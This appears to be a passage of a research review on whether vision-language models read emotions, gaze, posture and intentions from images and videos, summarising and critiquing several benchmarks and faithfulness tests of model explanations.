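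The annotators agreed on the labels for just over 1,200 cues. Of these, 27.3% were hallucinations, meaning they were not in the video. InternVL2 had misread 27.5% of the rest, or about 20% of the total. The remaining 53% or so were present and correctly interpreted, so the wrong prediction must have had another cause. Some of these cues were uninformative, and in other cases the answer depended on the dialogue, but the researchers give no overall figure for either. They chose the clips because the predictions had failed, so the shares do not show how often such errors occur in general.

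The researchers call misreading the most common failure, although hallucinated cues outnumber misread ones in these totals. Their claim comes from a further analysis, which extended the labels to a larger set of unlabelled cues with similar wording. In that analysis, the model handled smiles almost perfectly for joy but missed nearly all the relevant cues from brows and eyes. The result for smiles makes sense, because a smile means joy in most clips.

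The finished test has 994 questions about 433 clips. Each question names a cue present in the video and offers two interpretations of it, InternVL2's original and an alternative that GPT-4o-mini produced by negating the original or replacing its emotion. The table shows accuracy when the original interpretation was right and when it was wrong, each as a range across the two kinds of alternative.

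| | Original reading right (%) | Original reading wrong (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 93.5–97.3 | 5.5–13.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.3–93.8 | 22.8–25.4 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1–94.6 | 17.3–31.1 | 75.3 |
| People | 94.7–95.2 | 81.8–88.9 | 92.5 |

The percentages imply that the original reading was right for about three-quarters of the questions. A model that always chose it would therefore score about 75%, which is what the best models achieved. When the original reading was wrong, these models did far worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

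A model could produce this pattern without using the video, by choosing the usual meaning of the cue named in the question. A smile usually means joy, so such a model would be right about most smiles and wrong about the tearful man. Repeating the test without the video would show how much of the score comes from guessing this way, but the researchers do not report doing so. The results show a strong preference for a cue's usual meaning, but not that the models took the man's tears into account and misjudged them. The human scores come from only two people, who answered 100 questions each, and all the models are small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and early 2025.

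*VIBE* also can't show whether surrounding objects influenced the predictions. The prompts asked InternVL2 only about faces and bodies, so the cues would rarely have included an object such as a cake in the background.

### False claims about emotions

Two benchmarks test for emotional claims that the evidence does not support. *EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,742 yes-or-no questions in pairs. One question in each pair tests basic understanding and the other contains something false, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. One category covers overlooking, misinterpreting or inventing a cue, although these failures need different remedies. Another covers identifying the cues correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion, as InternVL2 did with the tearful man.

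Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 45.1% of the question pairs correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.2%, while guessing would give 25%. Two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (18.7%) and Emotion-LLaMA (15.4%), scored below chance. Emotion-LLaMA got 72.9% of the basic questions right but only 33.5% of those with false content, probably because it answered yes too often. These totals also include questions about speech, written reviews and textbook psychology, so they are a poor measure of how well the models read pictures.

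Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examine free descriptions instead. Their software breaks a model's account of a video into separate claims and sorts them into six types. Three concern perception (expression, action and audio), and three concern interpretation (immediate impressions, reasoning and the final conclusion). Another model then judges whether the evidence supports each claim. The emotion hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail:

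EHR = unsupported claims / all claims

The researchers tested 19 models on 532 samples. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 5.7% of claims about perception and 18.9% of claims about interpretation were unsupported. GPT-4o's rates were 19.2% and 25.9%. Several older or specialised models had higher rates for perception than for interpretation, such as Video-ChatGPT, with 41.7% and 31.3%. So as models became better at reporting what is visible, a larger share of their errors came from interpretation, which fits the gap that *SIV-Bench* found between visible elements and emotions.

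The automatic judgements agreed fairly well with those of three experts on 100 samples (r = 0.84). However, the judges were Qwen models, and the Qwen vision models had the lowest error rates, so the judges may have missed mistakes that they would have made themselves. None of the six types covers objects or settings, either. If a model described a guest's expression correctly but inferred her mood from the cake, the method would record at most a faulty interpretation, without identifying the cake as the cause. A model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

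### Images compared with descriptions

A model may recognize an expression when asked about it but fail to use it in a conversation. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AgentViSS, a set of 240 scenes based on the television series *Friends*. Models play the characters and talk to each other. They see a picture of the group and a portrait of each character, which the software edits when the character's expression changes. In one scene, Chandler claims to be fine but looks miserable, and Monica should notice and offer support.

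Each model played the scenes in two ways. In one, it received the images directly. In the other, it first described the visible expressions, actions and feelings in writing, then used that description to decide what to say. Three models judged whether each character had achieved its goals, giving a quarter of the credit for partial success. Two of these judges, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, also played characters, so they judged their own performances as well as other models'.

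The difference was large for the task of adapting to how the other characters looked and spoke. Averaged over seven models, the score was 49.6 with written descriptions and 31.2 with images alone:

| | Written description | Image alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 61.7 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.4 | 40.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 47.4 | 25.8 |
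| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 25.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 31.3 | 27.5 |

On the other three tasks, such as keeping to a character's style of handling conflict, the averages differed by less than two points.

Claude could evidently recognise the expressions but often did not use them when it received only the images. It wrote the descriptions itself from the same images, and people who checked descriptions from 10 scenes rated Claude's 2.94 out of 3 on average. Qwen3.5-9B's descriptions averaged only 2.09, and it gained much less from writing them.

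The comparison does not show that turning images into words helped, because the instruction to describe expressions also told the model that they mattered. Testing the model on the images directly, with a similar reminder, would separate the two effects. The judges also read the characters' private thoughts. A model that had just described Chandler's face was more likely to mention it in those thoughts, and may have received credit for noticing it even if its reply was much the same.

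Descriptions did not remove the difficulty either. Wan and colleagues identified 85 goals that depended on something visible, such as a change in another character's mood. Across both versions, models scored 56.5 on these goals, compared with 77.4 on goals they could reach mainly through dialogue. Models did even worse on the visible goals, and on adapting to others, when they had no visual information, so they made some use of the images even without describing them. However, the portraits mostly isolate the characters from their surroundings, so AgentViSS cannot show whether a cake beside Chandler would sway a model that overlooks his face.

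## Can models use gaze, posture and movement between people?

An expression shows what someone feels, but often not whom or what the feeling is about. People work this out from where the person's eyes point, which way the body faces, and how the people in a scene stand and move relative to each other. These cues usually agree. People tend to turn their heads towards what they are looking at, so a model could learn to judge gaze from the head alone and be right most of the time. Head direction would then be a spurious cue, like the cake, because it fails when someone glances sideways.

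### When the head and the eyes disagree

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, separated head orientation from gaze direction. They took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table with two to four objects on it, always looking at one of them. In some photographs he turned his head however he liked. In others he faced the object he was looking at. In the rest he faced one object and moved only his eyes to look at the others. Models answered by choosing an object from a list. The researchers showed each model every photograph 16 times with differently worded questions.

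The researchers had already screened 111 VLMs on 900 similar photographs, in which two women turned their heads freely. Of these models, 94 did not do significantly better than guessing, which would be right 42% of the time. The 59 human participants were right 89% of the time. The main study used five models, and the table shows their accuracy when the man turned his head freely. The human scores in the table come from the earlier photographs, which the researchers consider about equally hard.

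| | Two objects (%) | Three objects (%) | Four objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 41 | 30 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62 | 43 | 30 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 7B | 64 | 43 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 59 | 39 | 28 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

Low accuracy alone does not show which cue a model uses, so the researchers looked at how the answers changed. If a man faces a cup while his eyes move from the cup to a book and then to a phone, a model that uses the direction of his eyes will answer cup, book, phone. A model that uses only the direction of his head will answer cup every time, and one that guesses will answer at random.

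GPT-5.2 gave the same answer throughout 58% of such series, compared with about 20% expected by chance. It was right in 45% of the photographs where the head and eyes pointed the same way, but only 28% of those where they didn't. Its errors grew as the man's eyes moved further from the object he was facing. All five models showed these patterns.

A stricter test used only the photographs that showed at least three objects, with the man facing one and looking at another. When GPT-5.2 named one of those two objects, it chose the one he faced 62% of the time if the objects were widely spaced. Qwen3-VL did so 57% of the time across all spacings. The other three models did not clearly choose the faced object more often than the one he was looking at.

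Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the man's eyes had any influence on the models' answers. If so, the answers should shift away from the object he was facing when his eyes did. The answers of GPT-4o, InternLM and GLM shifted this way, but Qwen3-VL's did not. GPT-5.2's shifted only when the objects were far apart, which the researchers count as no effect. They conclude that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL effectively ignore the eyes. That may be slightly too strong for GPT-5.2, which was also the only one of the five models to do better on photographs taken from the front, where the eyes are easier to see.

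We can compare GPT-5.2 with three imaginary models that each follow one strategy perfectly. The figures for guessing assume equal numbers of scenes with two, three and four objects.

| | Head and eyes agree (% right) | Head and eyes disagree (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the eyes | 100 | 100 |
| Always follows the head | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses | 33 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 28 |

GPT-5.2 is much closer to guessing than to following head direction. When its answer stayed the same throughout a series, that answer was the object the man was facing in only about half of the cases. So head direction influences GPT-5.2 more than eye direction does, but the model uses head direction poorly too. Its low score probably comes more from missing the right cue than from relying on the wrong one.

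There are no human scores for the photographs in which the head and eyes point in different directions. People would probably do worse on these as well, since a sidelong glance gives them less information, but how much worse is unclear.

### Why do models miss the eyes?

Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Listing the objects from left to right, in case a model couldn't tell which one was the kettle, improved GPT-5.2 by only 2 points and GPT-4o by 1.5. Instructions to find the eyes and trace the line of sight made no significant difference to four of the five models. People managed with images of 448 by 448 pixels, and GPT-5.2 did no better with sharper copies of 100 photographs, so resolution isn't enough to explain the failures. Among the models in the first round, neither size nor release date predicted accuracy.

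However, every prompt told the models to answer with a letter and said they need not report any reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3-VL 8B to mark the point someone was looking at in ordinary photographs. With a plain prompt, the gaze direction implied by the marked point was wrong by 48.5° on average. Asking for a step-by-step analysis reduced the error to 36.2°, and adding two worked examples reduced it to 30.7°. The model could therefore extract more information about gaze than it used in a direct answer, though some of the improvement may come from reasoning about the scene rather than from the eyes.

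Zhang and colleagues think the main cause is the training data, in which eyes are rarely clear and heads usually point the same way as the eyes. To test this, they fine-tuned Gaze-LLE, a specialised model that locates the point a person is looking at. Gaze-LLE is a transformer, the type of network most VLMs use. Before fine-tuning, its answers followed head direction much more consistently than GPT-5.2's did. It was right 62.8% of the time when head and eyes pointed the same way and 15.7% of the time when they didn't.

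The researchers combined the photographs from both rounds, trained Gaze-LLE on 70% of them and tested it on 20%. Its accuracy rose to 70.0% when the head and eyes pointed the same way and to 34.2% when they did not. On photographs from the first round, it rose from 63.8% to 85.8%. The researchers conclude that the bias probably comes from the data rather than the architecture.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to depend less on the head without a change in its design. But 34.2% is only slightly better than guessing, and the random split put photographs of the same people, rooms and objects in both the training and the test set, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with those scenes. Gaze-LLE also has no language model, so fine-tuning it cannot rule out that a VLM could lose information about the eyes when it converts the image into tokens, or fail to use that information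 when it composes an answer.

### Locating a gaze target and recognising eye contact

Wang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence because they fine-tuned a VLM directly. They also compared VLMs with specialised systems on two kinds of task. In gaze following, the model receives the position of a person's head and marks the point that the person is looking at. In social gaze prediction, it receives the positions of two heads and answers one of three questions: whether one person is looking at the other's face, whether the two are looking at each other, or whether both are attending to the same thing (shared attention).

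The table shows results on 1,000 gaze-following examples and, for each social question, 500 pairs where the answer was yes and 500 where it was no. Distances are scaled so that the image's width and height each equal 1, and lower errors are better. F1 scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Distance error | Angle error | Looking at a face (F1) | Mutual gaze (F1) | Shared attention (F1) |
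|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTGS (specialised) | 0.096 | 11.0° | 0.847 | 0.902 | 0.817 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.131 | 16.4° | 0.802 | 0.850 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.164 | 22.4° | 0.769 | 0.879 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.211 | 29.9° | 0.706 | 0.804 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 0.107 | 14.2° | 0.836 | 0.932 | 0.723 |

The untuned VLMs were clearly worse than the specialised system at locating gaze targets. Fine-tuning halved Qwen3-VL's distance error, which suggests that much of its original weakness came from a lack of relevant training rather than a limit in its design. This supports Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on data, although the photographs did not separate head cues from eye cues.

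GPT-5.4 and Gemini came close to the specialised system on mutual gaze, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL did better. The models did less well on shared attention, so Wang and colleagues are generous in saying that the gap is also much smaller for social gaze in general. A model that answered yes to every question would be right for half the pairs and find all the true cases, which gives an F1 score of 0.667. GPT-5.4 (0.717) and Gemini (0.726) scored only a little higher than that on shared attention, and the untuned Qwen3-VL scored lower. All the models scored far above 0.667 on mutual gaze.

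The researchers suggest that VLMs do well on social gaze because their language models have learned about eye contact, conversation and shared attention. When the researchers gave the models the head positions without the image, accuracy fell almost to chance. The models therefore use the image, but they may not use the eyes. Two people facing each other across a small table are probably making eye contact, so a model could answer correctly from their bodies or from the fact that they are having a conversation. Step-by-step prompting helped Qwen3-VL locate gaze targets but did not improve its answers about mutual gaze.

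High scores on ordinary photographs don't rule out this kind of shortcut. Gaze-LLE and Moondream2, a VLM with a special function for gaze, score as well as people on GazeFollow, the collection Wang and colleagues used. On Zhang and colleagues' photographs in which the man turned his head freely, both scored well below people, and Gaze-LLE was right 47% of the time when there were four objects. A stronger test of mutual gaze would include people who face each other while one of them looks away, because a model that relied on bodies would wrongly report eye contact.

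### Finding a missing ball

Gaze and posture can also reveal something that can't be seen, as when everyone in a room turns towards a noise. In *Spot the Ball*, Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 150 frames from soccer, volleyball and basketball videos. They erased the ball, placed a grid of 60 squares over each frame and asked which square the ball had been in. The ball covered slightly more than two squares on average, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

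People guessed the ball's position correctly roughly 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the sport. None of the four models exceeded 17% in any sport with any of the three prompts. The models, all small or inexpensive, were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In volleyball, the models' guesses with the basic prompt were also farther from the ball, at 143 to 173 pixels on average, compared with 72 for people.

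The models still did better than random guessing, so they must have used something in the pictures. Balamurugan and colleagues suggest that the models relied on two shortcuts, choosing squares close to a player or close to the centre of the image. The evidence for the first is fairly good. About 90% of the models' guesses were near a player, compared with 65% to 75% of people's, but the ball was near a player in only 52% of the frames. This shortcut should cause the most trouble in volleyball, where players hit the ball instead of holding it, and the models did worst at that sport.

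The evidence for a habit of choosing the centre is much weaker, because people had it too. The researchers divided the share of guesses in the central squares by the share of balls that were there:

centre ratio = guesses in the centre / balls in the centre

A ratio above 1 means the central squares were chosen more often than the ball was there. Across all three sports, people had a ratio of 1.63, higher than the models' ratios. In basketball, all four models chose the centre too rarely, with ratios between 0.51 and 0.88. Gemini chose it too often in volleyball, at 1.70, but people were almost as high at 1.60. A preference for the centre therefore can't explain why people did better.

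The researchers also tried two prompts to direct the models' attention to the players. One said that the players' positions and gaze could help, and the other had the model answer questions about location, posture and gaze before guessing. Neither prompt consistently improved the guesses. With the second, the models mentioned gaze more often in their explanations, but Llama's average error in volleyball rose from 173 to 273 pixels.

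Balamurugan and colleagues interpret the human advantage as evidence that people use gaze and posture. People mention both in their explanations, but the experiment did not vary either. People may also have used their knowledge of the game, such as where a ball usually goes after a serve. Editing the pictures to blur the players' faces or turn their heads would show how much people and models depend on gaze. If people's accuracy fell and the models' did not, the models would not be using gaze.

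The answer format may also have widened the gap. In a gaze test by Wang and colleagues, VLMs did much worse when asked for a grid square instead of coordinates. The models in *Spot the Ball* had to name a square, while people only had to click on it. Some models may therefore have located the ball reasonably well but named the wrong square.

### Distance and facing direction

One person's posture isn't enough to show whether two people are interacting, so the two have to be compared. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models for information about such relations, using 250 three-second videos of everyday social actions. At least ten raters had scored each video on features such as the size of the scene, how far apart the people were, whether they faced each other, whether they were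 communicating, and how pleasant the scene was.

The models did not answer questions. Instead, the researchers recorded the internal values that each model computed for a video and used them to predict the average human rating. For each rating, they chose a weight for every internal value by ridge regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + α Σₖ wₖ²

Here yᵢ is the human rating of video i, xᵢ is the list of the model's values for it, and w is the list of weights. The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the ratings. The second penalises large weights, which makes the formula less likely to overfit the training videos, and α sets the size of the penalty. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 videos and measured the correlation between predicted and actual ratings on the other 50.

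Many vision models predicted the size of the scene about as well as people agreed with each other. They were much worse at predicting social ratings, and the type of network, its size and its training data made little difference. On average, language models given only written descriptions of the videos predicted whether people were acting jointly, how pleasant the scene was and how emotionally intense it was better than image models did. The best model for every social rating was a language model, although the study included far more image models.

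These language models had a considerable advantage because they were given descriptions written by people, who had been asked to include "actions and interactions". The writers had already recognised that someone was talking or helping, so the language models did not have to infer this from the videos. Still, the result suggests that a human viewer could get this information from the videos and that most vision models did not represent it in an easily usable form. A formula that only adds up weighted values might miss information that a VLM's language model could extract, so a VLM might still succeed with a vision model that scored low here.

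In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) asked what the vision models lacked. They estimated the three-dimensional positions of 45 points on each person's body in the same videos, which gives 270 numbers for two people. These numbers outperformed 99% of the vision models at predicting whether people were facing each other, 98% at predicting whether they were acting together physically, and 76% at predicting communication.

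Qin and Isik reduced the 270 numbers to 12, which gave each person's position in three dimensions and the direction that person faced. Across five ratings, the correlations fell by only 0.03 on average. A version without depth had correlations 0.29 lower than those of the full set, probably because two people who appear side by side in a picture may be several metres apart in depth.

The researchers then added the 12 numbers to the values from each vision model to see whether they contributed anything new:

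| Human rating | Average gain in correlation | Share of models that improved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facing each other | 0.29 | 99 |
| Communicating | 0.15 | 92 |
| Distance between people | 0.08 | 87 |
| Acting together physically | 0.08 | 66 |
| Size of the scene | 0.06 | 92 |

The largest gain, in rating whether people face each other, is the least surprising because the added numbers describe which way people face. The gain for communication is more informative, because people can face each other or communicate without doing both. This gain suggests that most of these models represent the arrangement of bodies poorly and that better information about it would help them recognise an interaction.

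Qin and Isik also conclude that people depend on these three-dimensional features when they judge social scenes. Their results are consistent with this, but predicting people's ratings does not show how people made them. The 12 numbers might predict ratings of communication because people who talk usually face each other, even if the raters were looking at mouths and hands. A better test would change the facing direction and keep the gestures the same.

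People's position and direction are better cues than props because they concern the people themselves, but a model that relied only on them would also have learned a shortcut. Passengers on a train often sit close together and face each other without interacting, and friends may talk while walking side by side.

The study reveals little about movement, because the researchers averaged each person's position over the whole clip. A handshake and a shove could look similar after averaging. The averaged positions were enough to predict several broad ratings, but telling friendly contact from hostile contact would probably require the movement itself. The models in the mime experiment often misread even a single person's movement.

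### Do models prefer social interpretations?

Models may favour social interpretations of a scene even if they often miss gaze and posture. Aparcedo, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *VISTA* that when a video contains both social and physical information, models interpret it mainly in terms of identity and emotion, which they call a "social-first bias". They also describe "semantic-intent inflation", in which a model attributes intentions or feelings to people when the video supports only a simpler account of their position or movement.

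The test contains 11,814 pairs of a video and a description. In each frame, the model has to draw a box around the person, animal or object described, and its score depends on how much the box overlaps with the correct one. All 11 models were open, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL2.5 and several older systems.

The scores do not measure either bias directly. The researchers support their claims about the biases with individual examples, which have simpler explanations. In one, the description is of a man in a suit running to a woman with long hair. CogVLM correctly finds the man, and the researchers say that it relied on the suit instead of the running. This may be true, but using a suit to identify someone does not require a social interpretation of the scene. In another, the description is of an adult leaning on a table, but the person at the table is a child. The model draws a box around an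 adult, perhaps because it matched the word "adult".

The scores are better evidence of whether models use actions. Each video had a short description of a person, such as "a man in a suit", and a longer one that also included his action. The longer description should have helped a model that used the action to find him, but seven of the 11 models did worse with it. CogVLM's score fell from 60.6 to 50.1, while the score of the strongest model, Qwen3-VL, rose from 62.9 to 64.4. The longer descriptions often mention other people and objects, so some models may have boxed one of those instead.

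Models also had more trouble when the people or things involved were of the same kind, scoring an average of about 42 for interactions between two people, compared with 51.6 for those between a person and an animal. A model can often use category to find the right one when a description mentions a person and a dog, but with two people it may have to work out who is approaching whom, unless their clothes differ. Recent models could mostly work this out in *ROLECUE*, but its simple images showed only two people, in different-coloured shirts.

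A model could prefer social interpretations and still fail to use social cues. For example, it could base a social interpretation on a prop, describing a quarrel as a celebration because it saw a cake. The captions that added absent people to pictures of tableware were similar. Measuring the bias would require videos known to show either an interaction or none, such as two people talking and two people merely standing close together. If models mistook standing for talking more often than the reverse, they would be biased towards social interpretations, and changing the props or postures would show what caused the bias.

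### When removing the image helps

In the experiments so far, models observe other people, but *Belief Without Behavior* places them in a game where they must use gaze, movement and expression themselves. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had two characters, each controlled by a model, move around a virtual room with two boxes. One character knows which box contains a reward and either helps the other character find the reward or tries to mislead it. Both can move, turn and change their expressions, and every third round they also talk. The uninformed character ends up with whichever box it came closest to.

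Most of the 11 VLMs failed at the first step, because the character that knew the answer did not move or look consistently towards either box. Even when it did, the other character usually failed to respond. A hybrid system with a separate component for tracking beliefs succeeded in every condition, so success was possible. The VLMs were all open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models might do better.

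Yan and colleagues also changed or removed the images to see whether the models used them. For MiniCPM-V 4.5 8B, this made almost no difference. InternVL3.5 8B produced better signals without the images, which suggests that the images interfered with its output.

The result is limited evidence about visual social cues because the models also received a written account of the game, including where everything was and how the characters felt. A model with this information may not need the picture to decide which way to turn, so ignoring the picture would be reasonable. InternVL3.5 also improved in the signals it produced, not in its ability to interpret another character's gaze. To test that ability, the researchers could leave the other character's position and direction out of the written account, so that the model could get them only from the image.

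## Do a model's stated reasons show which cues it used?

Asking a model which cue it used is the simplest method, but it isn't enough, because a model can give a good reason for an answer it reached in another way. If a model answers that a student is cheating because his eyes are on his neighbour's paper, it seems to have used the cue a person would, but it may have used another. To check, a tester has to change the cue the model named and see whether the answer changes.

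### Intentions in 30 photographs

Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, gave four models 30 photographs, mostly from stock collections, and asked what the people intended or felt, which visual cues revealed it, and what might happen next. The researchers scored the replies by hand against their own descriptions. A reply earned 1 point for the right keywords or synonyms, 0.5 if it was partly correct and 0 if it had no relevant keywords, so the maximum in each column is 30.

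| | Intention | Visual cues | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 27 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17 | 16.5 | 16 |
| LLaVA 7B | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

The two GPT models scored close to the maximum, but the researchers had left out photographs with ambiguous cues, so the errors are more informative than the scores. No model recognised that someone was cheating in an exam, and the replies described the person as focused or multitasking. All four models mistook a cassock and stole for graduation robes. DeepSeek described bullying as an "amusing interaction" and a police interrogation as a hospital scene. The researchers link DeepSeek's errors to a tendency to treat a direct gaze as engagement and an averted one as disinterest, which would mean that it used the right cue but misread it.

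They also claim that smaller models sometimes infer the right intention from the wrong cues. Checking this would require the scores for individual photographs, not just the totals. DeepSeek scored 17 points for intention and 16.5 for cues. It may have earned them on largely the same photographs, or it may have named no correct cue in as many as 13 photographs whose intention it got right.

The scoring also favours the claim. The researchers ignored misidentified objects when scoring intentions but deducted half a point for them when scoring cues. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, mistook a purse for a camera but still got the intention right. Misnaming the object doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

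*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) scored answers and reasons jointly, though the reasons concern social norms, not visual cues. For each of 1,853 questions about videos filmed from a participant's viewpoint, each model chose the most appropriate next action and then the best justification. o4-mini chose the right action 60.2% of the time, the right justification 52.3% and both 50.0%, so about one in six of its correct actions came with a wrong justification. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best overall, the figure was about one in eleven. People scored 92.4% on all three measures, so their correct actions always came with the right justification.

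A model's reasons can also differ from people's even when its answers are fairly good. In *Social Genome*, Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025) had people answer 1,486 questions about 272 videos of social interactions and list the evidence they used. People answered 85.3% of the questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash 74.4% and GPT-4o 71.0%. The researchers used embeddings to compare each step in a model's reasoning with the closest human step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was below 0.5 for every model. Video-ChatGPT's steps were the closest to people's in most of the tests, but it was one of the two least accurate models.

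### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong cues

In an invented example, a photograph shows a student looking at his neighbour's answers during an exam. His phone lies switched off at the edge of his desk. A tester asks the model what the student is doing and how it can tell.

| Answer | Cue named | Reply | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | He is cheating, because he is looking at her answers. | The model read his gaze correctly. |
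| Right | Wrong | He is cheating, because there is a phone on his desk. | The model used a shortcut from phones to cheating. |
| Wrong | Right | He is checking her work for her, because he is looking at her answers. | The model noticed his gaze but misread it. |
| Wrong | Wrong | He is taking a break, because there is a phone on his desk. | The model missed his gaze and relied on the phone. |

A test that scores only the answer would treat the first two replies as equally good. Asking which cue the model used distinguishes them, but the last column is still a guess until the tester edits the photograph. If the model used the student's gaze, turning his eyes to his own paper should change the answer, and erasing the phone should not. These edits might show that a model named the gaze in the first reply but used the phone, or mentioned the phone in the second reply but used the gaze.

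The edits also help explain wrong answers. If the model recognises the cheating once the phone is removed, it could already read the gaze but gave the phone more weight. If it still describes a break, the tester should ask it where the student is looking. *VIBE* examined which of the cues a model named were hallucinated, misinterpreted or uninformative, but that does not show whether the prediction depended on them.

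### Why the stated cue may not be the cue used

A model that answers first and explains afterwards generates the explanation from the picture, the question and its own answer, so the explanation need not reflect what led to the answer. After answering "cheating" because of the phone, for example, it could cite the student's gaze or the reason people usually give. Writing out the reasoning first (chain-of-thought) does not remove the problem, because the answer can still depend on parts of the picture that the reasoning leaves out.

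Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested this by adding cues to 100 questions about which of two outlined objects was closer to the camera. The cue pointed to the right object in one version of each question and the wrong object in the other. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint naming an answer, and others were in the picture, such as a thicker outline around one object. When a model got the first version right and the second wrong, they checked whether its reasoning cited the cue as a factor.

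Most of the models almost never mentioned the cue, however much it affected their accuracy. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, mentioned it more often, but they mentioned visual cues less than text ones. Some reasoning also led to the right object and then abruptly switched to the other. These results suggest that models may also rely on props without mentioning them, since props are visual cues that no one has pointed out to the model. But judging distance is a very different task from judging intentions, and OpenAI releases only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, which may leave out a cue that the full version contained.

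### Editing the cue that a model names

Explanations that reflect what actually influenced an answer are called faithful. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated a test for this with image editors similar to those that erase objects. The model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. A language model extracts the visual cue that the explanation cites and writes an instruction to change it. The editor changes the picture, and the model answers and explains again. A judge, also a language model, then gives two scores of 0 or 1, one for whether the new answer fits the edit and one for whether the new explanation does. The final score multiplies them and averages over the cited cues:

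CCS = (1/k) Σᵢ answerᵢ × explanationᵢ

CCS stands for Counterfactual Consistency Score, and k is the number of cues edited. In one example, a model identified a sport as rugby because the ball was oval. The editor replaced the ball with a round football, but the model still answered rugby and described the ball as oval, so it scored 0.

On 120 pictures with one edit each, average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores depend heavily on which model extracts the cues and judges the replies. When Qwen3-235B did this instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555. The next-best models scored about the same with the original judge, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead is uncertain.

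The first version of the test also treated an unchanged answer as a sign of failure, which is often unfair. If a man is shouting with a raised arm, the scene may still be a quarrel after the arm is lowered. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by accepting an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation doesn't cite the altered cue. It also checks that each edit changed the intended region and left most of the rest of the image alone.

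It has 300 picture-question pairs, with up to two edits in succession. Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest, at 0.60, and the other five models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. Answers tended to fit the edits better than explanations did. After one edit, Gemma 3 27B's answer was consistent with the picture 62% of the time, and its explanation only 46%. Two people who scored 100 of the edits agreed on 88, and the automatic judge matched them on 83 of those, so the scoring seems reasonably reliable.

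Ding and colleagues rightly take a pass to mean only that they found no inconsistency, since a model might describe the edited picture correctly without having used the cited cue in its original answer. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model in the rugby example may have used the ball's shape at first and then failed to see that the new ball was round.

Testing only the cues a model names can also miss a prop that it never mentions. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) starts from the picture instead. An editor erases one object, whether or not the model cited it, and the test measures how far the model's answer probabilities move:

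shift = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. A shift of 0 means the probabilities did not change, and a shift of 1 means all the probability moved to other answers. If explanations are faithful, they should mention an object more often when erasing it causes a large shift. In a hypothetical case, erasing a student's phone might lower the probability of "cheating" from 80% to 30%, which is a shift of 0.5 if there is only one other answer. An explanation that never mentioned the phone would be evidence that the model's explanations are unfaithful.

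The test used more than 5,000 pairs of pictures from two collections and eight open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-38B. When the models answered first, the correlation between mentions and shifts averaged 0.30 on one collection and 0.26 on the other. When they reasoned first, it averaged 0.20 and 0.13. The explanations therefore carried only a little information about which objects mattered.

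It would be surprising if reasoning first made explanations less faithful, and noise may explain part of the difference. As a control, the editor reproduced 500 pictures without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, the average shift was 0.035 for these copies and 0.096 when an object was erased. When it reasoned first, the shifts were 0.079 and 0.138, so the shift with every object still in place was more than half as large as the shift after an erasure. Shifts unrelated to the erased object would weaken the correlation even if the explanations were faithful.

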